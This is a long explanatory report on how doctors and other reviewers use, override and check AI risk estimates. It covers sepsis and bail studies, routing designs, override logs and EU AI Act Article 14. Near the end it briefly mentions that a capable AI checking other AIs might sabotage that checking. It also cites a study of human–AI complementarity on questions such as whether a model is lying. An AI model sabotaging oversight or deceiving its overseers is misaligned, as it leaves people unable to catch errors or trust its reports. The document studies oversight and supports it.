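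The study is better evidence of how far doctors move towards advice than of whether advice makes them more accurate. The share of accurate estimates rose by 27 percentage points when the algorithm gave a range in months, and by 33 points when it also compared the patient with the doctor's other patients. The share changed by only 2 points when the algorithm gave the comparison alone, such as "a poor prognosis". If the range had been wrong, the same readiness to move towards it would have counted as automation bias or anchoring.

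The new estimates hardly affected what the oncologists recommended. The share who would refer the patient to palliative care or discuss future care changed by about one percentage point. Survival estimates did not change care in the SUPPORT trial either.

### Negotiating with advice about sepsis

When advice has several parts, a reviewer can accept some and reject others. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 ICU clinicians thought aloud while deciding how to treat four patients with sepsis, whose cases came from real records. For three of the patients, they saw a model's recommendation on both intravenous fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. The model was trained on past patients' treatment and survival.

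Sivaraman and colleagues found four patterns in how clinicians responded to the advice. Seven ignored it in all their decisions. Twelve negotiated with it, following some parts and changing or rejecting others. One of them first agreed to start the drug, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and decided to add some. Of the other five, some considered each recommendation and accepted or rejected it as a whole, and the rest relied on the advice, accepting at least part of it every time.

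Clinicians chose the same treatment as the model in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice, and in 33% when they didn't. Each figure for a single version of the display is based on 24 decisions, so 42% is ten decisions and 33% is eight. In two of the four cases, the model's advice also matched what most senior doctors chose without it, so agreement with the model is a poor measure of reliance on it.

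The advice may have influenced clinicians' decisions without bringing them into agreement with the model. Clinicians who saw it chose the senior doctors' usual treatment in 50% of cases, compared with 63% without it. Of the 36 decisions that departed from the usual treatment, only six fully matched the model's advice. Some clinicians may have chosen a mixture that differed from both the model's advice and what most senior doctors would have done. Nobody knows whether those mixtures were better or worse, because the right treatment for these patients is unknown.

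Explanations made clinicians rate the advice as more useful but did not change how often they agreed with it. Explanations also had little effect on how clinicians responded to faulty output in the study by Jabbour and colleagues.

### When the pair beats the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

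People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination did better than both when people alone outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI when the AI alone outperformed people (g = −0.54). People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

One experiment used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

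| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People seem to have handled disagreements with the AI better in the bird task than in the hotel review task. This comparison assumes that their errors and the AI's were independent, and that they changed no answer on which both agreed. For hotel reviews, either the person or the AI, but not both, would have been right in 48 of 100 cases. People would have answered 69% of these correctly by always following the AI, but they managed about 60%. For birds, only one would have been right in 36 of 100 cases. People would have answered 61% of these correctly by always keeping their own answer, and they managed about 86%.

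Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Alternatively, some errors may be easier to check. Someone who can't name a bird may still see that it doesn't match the AI's answer, whereas a fake review contains no such obvious clue. In both tasks the person and the AI judged the same text or picture, so neither result shows how people perform when they have information the AI lacks.

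*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update to the earlier review, found the same pattern with generative AI. The researchers used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all absent from that review. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so extraction errors may remain.

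Explanations did not significantly affect performance in the 2024 review, but in the update people gained more from AI that explained its answers. This association comes from comparing experiments that also differ in many other ways, so it does not overturn the result of the direct test by Jabbour and colleagues. Results also varied widely in both reviews, and an average across hotel reviews, essays and X-rays can't predict how a particular ICU would do.

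### How reliance changes with use

A reviewer may trust a model differently on her first day with it than a year later. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) define separate effects for these stages in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. The invented figures below show doctors' accuracy on the same day, by whether they have used the model before and whether they have it now.

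| Past use | With the model today | Without the model today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 75% |
| Six months | 77% | 72% |

The immediate effect is the gain from seeing the model for the first time, here 5 points (80 minus 75). The habituation effect is the change from being used to it, here a loss of 3 points (77 minus 80). The global effect is the sum of the two, 2 points, and is the difference between always having the model and never having it. The skilling effect compares doctors who have just lost the model with doctors who never had it. Here it is −3 points (72 minus 75), which would mean the doctors' own skills had declined.

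With habituation, doctors may stop checking a model that has usually been right, or start ignoring one that raises too many false alarms, as the high override rates for drug alerts suggest. They may also learn where the model fails and rely on it more selectively. Early experience seems to matter, since mistakes at the start can make people distrust later advice that is correct. In the mammogram experiment, the researchers made the system's first ten suggestions correct so that it would seem credible, which may be one reason the radiologists followed the wrong ones so often.

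Doctors who use a model can learn from it or come to depend on it, which changes the decisions they make without it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with such changes. Many trials randomise each decision, so the same doctor sees the model for one patient and not for the next. Her earlier use of the model can then affect her unaided decisions and bias the comparison. The study of Spanish family doctors has this weakness. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising when each doctor starts and stops using the model, with some doctors having it throughout and others never, so that a trial can estimate all four effects.

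## Designing human review of AI risk estimates

A hospital that adopts a risk model has to decide when its doctors see the model's estimate and what they may do with it. These rules can affect how many errors the same doctor and model make. Five designs cover most of the possibilities, and a hospital can combine them.

### Free override

The simplest arrangement shows the doctor the model's estimate and lets her replace it whenever she disagrees. It needs no preparation, and she can react to anything, including a broken model. The hotline workers in Allegheny County could overrule their model on most calls when a software fault corrupted its scores.

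When doctors see the estimate first and can override it for any reason, a disagreement based on a new scan counts the same as one from a doctor who is gloomier than usual. Bail judges worked under this design, and most of them seem to have done worse than the algorithm. Seeing the estimate first also exposes doctors to automation bias, so they may follow a faulty model, and they may still overrule a sound one.

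### Override only with a stated fact

A stricter rule, based on Meehl's broken-leg example, lets doctors override the model's estimate only if they can name a relevant fact missing from its inputs or an input that is wrong. The screen lists those inputs next to the estimate. Doctors can't override the estimate just because they interpret the same blood results differently.

The evidence for this rule is indirect. The bail judges who beat the algorithm seem to have used private information, and some of the Cleveland disagreements about discharge involved facts the model lacked, but neither study tested the rule.

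People can nearly always find a fact if they want one, as the Oregon admissions experiment showed with applicants' special strengths. Requiring doctors to cite a fact when they override an estimate achieves nothing if the form accepts "looks frail" for every patient over 80. It also prevents overrides by a doctor who has noticed something real but can't put it into words. For a trial period, a hospital could accept "bedside impression" as a reason and then check how often those overrides were right.

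### A separate estimate, merged by formula

In this design, the doctor enters her own probability before seeing the model's, so she cannot anchor on it. A formula with weights fitted to past patients then combines the two estimates, as in the SUPPORT study, and the team sees the result.

This design has the best evidence on accuracy. The merged forecasts ranked patients better than the model alone in SUPPORT, in the study of daily ICU forecasts and in the study of children. But the researchers in all three merged the forecasts afterwards, so the studies don't show what happens when staff act on the merged number.

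The hospital needs an estimate for every patient, records of many past cases, and new weights whenever the model changes. Self-fulfilling predictions in those records can make the formula give too much weight to the doctors' estimates. The design still needs an override for broken-leg cases, where decisive information is missing from the formula, such as a new scan.

### Several less expert reviewers

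When no senior doctor is free, two or three junior doctors or nurses can each record an estimate without conferring, and the hospital can average them. In the 1990 ICU study, the average of a resident's and a fellow's estimates was slightly better than the attending physician's.

Majority votes help for the same reason. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) paid people recruited online to check 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual errors. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of five or six raters was right 80.6% of the time. If the raters' errors had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time, so the raters were often wrong about the same sentences.

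Shared errors and demands on staff time limit this design. Three people must assess each patient, which makes sense for a few difficult cases but not for a whole ward.

### Learning to defer

A hospital can also let a computer decide which cases need a person. Researchers call this learning to defer, a problem that *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces to David Madras and colleagues. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) use past cases that include the expert's decisions to train a classifier that makes predictions and a "rejector" that hands cases to the expert. Later methods choose among several experts.

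If all errors are equally costly, the rule is to defer a case with inputs x when

model's chance of error at x > reviewer's chance of error at x + cost of review,

with the cost of review measured as a fraction of an error. Suppose a well-calibrated model forecasts survival for two patients, with risks of death of 22% and 35%. Those risks are also its chances of being wrong. Past records suggest that the doctor would be wrong about 15% of patients like the first and 33% of patients like the second, and a review costs as much as 0.05 of an error.

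| Patient | Model's chance of error | Doctor's chance of error plus cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 22% | 22% | 20% | Doctor |
| Risk of 35% | 35% | 38% | Model |

The model is less certain about the patient with a 35% risk, but the doctor finds such patients almost as hard to assess, so reviewing the other patient would reduce the chance of error more. Sending reviewers the cases where the model is least certain therefore only approximates the best use of their time. Where a missed death is worse than a false alarm, the system should choose cases by how much review reduces expected harm rather than the chance of error.

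The rejector decides which cases to send to a doctor using only the data available to the model. If a patient's wife has just reported that he has spent three months in bed, the rejector treats him like any other patient with the same blood results and may never send his case to a doctor. This approach also relies on doctors staying as accurate as they were in the records, but their work changes once they see mostly difficult cases.

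### One caseload under three designs

The figures below are illustrative. A model and a doctor each forecast whether the same 1,000 patients will survive, and each is wrong about 150 of them. For 50 of the patients, the doctor knows a decisive fact that the model lacks.

| Patients | Number | Model's errors | Doctor's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate far from the cutoff | 700 | 35 | 70 |
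| Model's estimate near the cutoff | 250 | 90 | 75 |
| Far from the cutoff, decisive fact missing | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| Near the cutoff, decisive fact missing | 20 | 10 | 2 |

Suppose that under free override the doctor replaces the forecast whenever she disagrees with it. Under the stated-fact rule, she replaces it only for the 50 patients with a decisive fact. Under routing, she decides for the 270 patients near the cutoff, and the model's forecast is used for the rest.

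| Design | Patients the doctor assesses | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 150 |
| Free override | 1,000 | 150 |
| Override only with a stated fact | 1,000 | 130 |
| Routing | 270 | 127 |
| Routing plus stated-fact override | 1,000 | 115 |

Routing does about as well as the stated-fact rule with roughly a quarter of the work, but it leaves 15 errors among patients for whom the doctor never had a chance to report the decisive fact. Using both designs removes most of these errors.

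Both gains are easily lost. If the doctor also cites weak facts in 40 other disagreements and is right in only 10 of them, the stated-fact rule makes 150 errors, the same as the model alone. Routing helps only if the doctor is better than the model near the cutoff. If she made 100 errors among the 250 patients there instead of 75, routing would produce 152 errors, two more than the model alone. This is a real risk in intensive care, where the Chicago staff disagreed most about the patients whose outcomes were hardest to predict.

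### Reviewers who are less accurate than the AI

A reviewer who is less accurate than the model on average can still help if the system can identify the cases where she is more accurate. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI was correct on 87.7% of the sentences, well ahead of the human majority. It answered each question 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid answers that agreed. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, the AI was correct 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Passing those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

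Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the raters saw the web pages and quotations the AI had found but not its verdict. That is 29% fewer errors than the AI made alone. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

When the display included the AI's reasoning and verdict, the raters did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong. Showing only the evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did no measurable harm where it was wrong. But by a later round, practice had raised unaided accuracy from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made the raters less accurate. A hospital would have to repeat such tests as its staff gained experience.

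A broader test was less encouraging. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 3,957 questions like those that people overseeing AI must answer, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or a model is lying. They compared the majority answer of three online raters with that of an AI model, Sonnet.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
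| Humans wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Perfect routing between the humans and the AI would get 78.0% right, compared with 65.3% for the AI alone and 62.5% for the humans alone. The researchers tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even with the routing rule that turned out best for each combination, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below the better of the human and the AI. In an earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), humans were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, and routing gained 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone.

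Some of that 12.7% was probably never available, because a person who guesses on yes-or-no questions will be right on about half of the ones the AI gets wrong, and no router can predict which half. Still, the human answers added something that a second AI would not have supplied as well. Human errors had a correlation of 0.41 with the AI's, while the errors of two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.60 with each other.

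AI assistance seems to have reduced this independence. Unaided committees were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Committees that had seen three candidate answers from the model were right on only 20.6% of them, although their overall accuracy was almost the same (61.7%). In another setup, the AI split the task into parts and filled in most of the answers. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but people corrected only 21.8% of the AI's errors, down from 36.2%. Shi and colleagues did not design these comparisons to establish cause, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the drop. But a hospital that tracked only its doctors' overall accuracy could miss such a loss.

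Unlike these raters, an ICU doctor who has examined the patient has private information, so she may have more to add than her overall accuracy suggests.

### Testing whether a reviewer adds information

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test of whether doctors use information that a model's inputs lack. The null hypothesis is that they don't and, if so, their decisions are unrelated to outcomes among patients with the same inputs. The test has four steps.

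1. Pair patients whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the doctors' errors over all the pairs.
3. For each pair, toss a coin and, if it lands heads, swap the two decisions. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times. If the real decisions have fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled ones, the doctors were telling apart patients whom the inputs could not.

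Suppose an algorithm receives the same inputs for two patients. The doctor admits one and sends the other home, and only the admitted patient turns out to need hospital care. Swapping those decisions would create two errors. If the doctor had been guessing, a swap would be as likely to remove errors as to create them.

The researchers applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding from the stomach or bowel. The Glasgow-Blatchford score rates these patients using nine facts, including blood pressure and haemoglobin. A decision to admit counted as right if the patient later needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. The doctors admitted 86% of patients and were right about 55%. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right about 60%. It would also have admitted 98% of the patients who needed admission,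 compared with 99% for the doctors.

The doctors must have known something that the score leaves out, even though the score could have replaced them on accuracy alone. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs, removed them in two and made no difference in the other 956. If the doctors had been guessing, the 44 pairs where swapping mattered would have split about evenly. They may have known, for example, whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely.

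The result may be flawed because only admitted patients could receive urgent hospital treatment, which counted as proof that they needed admission. Alur and colleagues reply that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the treatment, and that the count of returning patients catches many wrong discharges. These points reduce the problem but don't remove it. The method also works poorly when a model has hundreds of inputs, because hardly any two patients match. A hospital can then pair patients by the model's estimate instead, which tests whether doctors add anything to that model.

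### Information that cannot change the decision

Even real information is useless for a decision if it never changes what anyone does. Suppose a model gives a patient an 8% risk of death, and the hospital raises an alarm at 10%, treating one missed death as being as bad as nine false alarms. An examination would worry the doctor about one in five such patients. Those patients have a 24% risk, which is above the alarm threshold, and the rest have a 4% risk.

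If one unit is the harm caused by a false alarm, raising the alarm for a worrying patient prevents an average of 0.24 × 9 = 2.16 units of harm and causes 0.76, a net gain of 1.40. Since one patient in five is worrying, each examination reduces harm by an average of 0.28 units. If the hospital's alarm threshold were 30%, the examination would have no benefit, because neither the 24% risk for worrying patients nor the 4% risk for the others would reach the threshold.

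Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that this calculation gives the full value of consulting a reviewer whenever the choice is among a fixed set of actions. They tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists and a model had read for five conditions, giving 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. The radiologists' extra information had some decision value in all 25 combinations when the threshold was 50%, but none in 18 of them when it was 83%.

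The idea also helps a hospital choose which cases to review. The researchers compared ways of choosing X-rays for review when the line is at 50% and there is time to review a tenth of them.

| How the system chose 100 of every 1,000 X-rays | Extra correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Expected value of changing the decision | 88 |
| Model's estimate nearest the line | 74 |
| Expected gain in predictive information | 46 |
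| At random | 39 |
| A learning-to-defer method | 29 |

These gains are far larger than they would be with a good model. Reviewing X-rays at random corrected 39 decisions per 100 reviews, so the model must have been wrong very often. A decision also counted as correct if it matched the majority of the other four radiologists. The ranking of the methods is more informative than the size of the gains. Choosing the estimates nearest the line is simple and works well, and it doesn't require predicting what the reviewer will say.

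### Keeping and scoring an override log

A hospital needs records of its own overrides to know which ones to allow. Singh and colleagues propose recording the patient's condition, the recommendation, whether the clinician accepted, changed or rejected it, what the clinician did instead, the clinician's identity, the circumstances and the later outcome. For risk estimates, the log should also include the clinician's own estimate, entered before seeing the model's, and the reason for any override.

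The next table scores an invented log of 220 overrides by stated reason.

| Stated reason | Overrides | Reviewer right | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact the model lacked | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| An input that was wrong | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| A different reading of the same facts | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| No reason given | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| All | 220 | 108 | 49% |

The hospital should keep allowing overrides based on missing or wrong facts, which accounted for 80 cases, and discourage the rest. Separating overrides by reason reveals this difference, whereas the overall precision of 49% suggests that overriding achieves nothing. The hospital should also score added and cancelled alarms separately, because their break-even precision differs, and be suspicious of forecasts of death that led to the end of treatment.

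Each reason for an override also calls for a different response. If a clinician overrides because of a fact that isn't in the model's inputs, Singh and colleagues would add it. Where experienced clinicians disagree with the model on the same facts, they would retrain the model. If a clinician overrides because she lacks a skill, she needs training and the model should stay as it is. Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so the researchers expect to infer the reason from patterns of behaviour. Requiring clinicians to record a reason would help, though some will choose whichever one the system accepts.

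Measuring an individual reviewer's precision takes many overrides. A doctor who was right in 12 of 20 overrides has a precision of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. Even with 100 overrides, the margin is about 10 points either way. One remedy is to blend her record with the group's by adding, for example, 20 imaginary overrides at the group's precision of 49%. This lowers her estimate to about 55%, and the imaginary cases matter less as her real ones accumulate.

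An override log gives little evidence of whether reviewers agree with the recommendations they accept. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought, so her acceptances provide almost no information. A hospital can find out what such a reviewer would have decided alone by hiding the model's output for some cases while still recording it. Wang and Baiocchi call this silent deployment.

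### Keeping the right to override

Accountability would be one argument for allowing overrides even if a log showed that they lowered accuracy for every reviewer and every reason. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, argue that responsibility normally follows the person who makes the decision, so a clinician who reviews and endorses an AI's output answers for it. If nobody does this, they argue, it is unclear who is responsible, and the patient has no one to appeal to. Their examples include tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software can classify a chest X-ray without a human reader. They want such systems to be built so that humans can override them.

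Patients' values are another reason for human review. A model may correctly estimate that a man has a 40% chance of surviving on a ventilator, and he may still refuse ventilation. His doctor then overrides a recommendation but accepts the estimate, so this argument supports human review of treatment decisions more than review of forecasts.

Models also fail in ways that don't show up in their average accuracy, for example when a data feed breaks or a new disease arrives. Suppose overrides lower accuracy by one percentage point in normal times and raise it by 25 points during a fault. They then improve overall accuracy only if faults affect more than about 4% of cases, or two weeks a year. The case for overrides is stronger if errors during a fault are unusually harmful, or if nobody else would notice the fault.

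Jain and colleagues add reasons specific to advanced AI. Human values change, and an AI cannot know what people want in a new situation unless someone asks them. A capable AI used to check other AIs might also sabotage the checking, so people need a way to supervise it that does not depend on its reports.

One objection to requiring human review is that a nominal check can be worse than none. A doctor who has three minutes, the same chart as the model and no authority to delay a decision will approve most errors. Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. The doctor's signature may still reassure patients and lead a hospital to buy a weaker model, and she may be blamed for a mistake she had little chance of catching. In Tanzania, where screening programmes use software to read X-rays because radiologists are scarce, requiring human review of every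 X-ray could lead to approvals without a real check or to fewer screenings.

One can object to pretending that human review works and still accept doctors' right to override risk estimates. A hospital can let doctors override any estimate without claiming that they check every one. If it claims that review catches errors, it can test this by planting faulty estimates in simulated cases and publishing the share that reviewers find.

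### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page says that providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to

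- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions,
- stay aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case,
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum uses.

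Article 14 therefore guarantees that reviewers can override the system freely, but it does not require anyone to show that overrides improve decisions. Requiring reviewers to be aware of automation bias is also a weak protection. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had been trained to evaluate AI output, and they still did worse when some of its advice was faulty. The word "effectively" could support a stricter reading, in which a provider must show that reviewers catch errors.

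None of these duties applies yet. They were postponed by an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing. The date for high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety rules is 2 August 2028. These products include AI-enabled medical devices, so the 2028 date would apply to an ICU risk model that counts as a high-risk device. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects the AI Act to apply to medical devices on top of the existing device rules.

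The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a first standard, on providers' quality management, in October 2026, and are still developing the others. Providers that follow such standards are legally presumed to comply, so the remaining standards may determine whether "effective" oversight must include measuring what reviewers catch.
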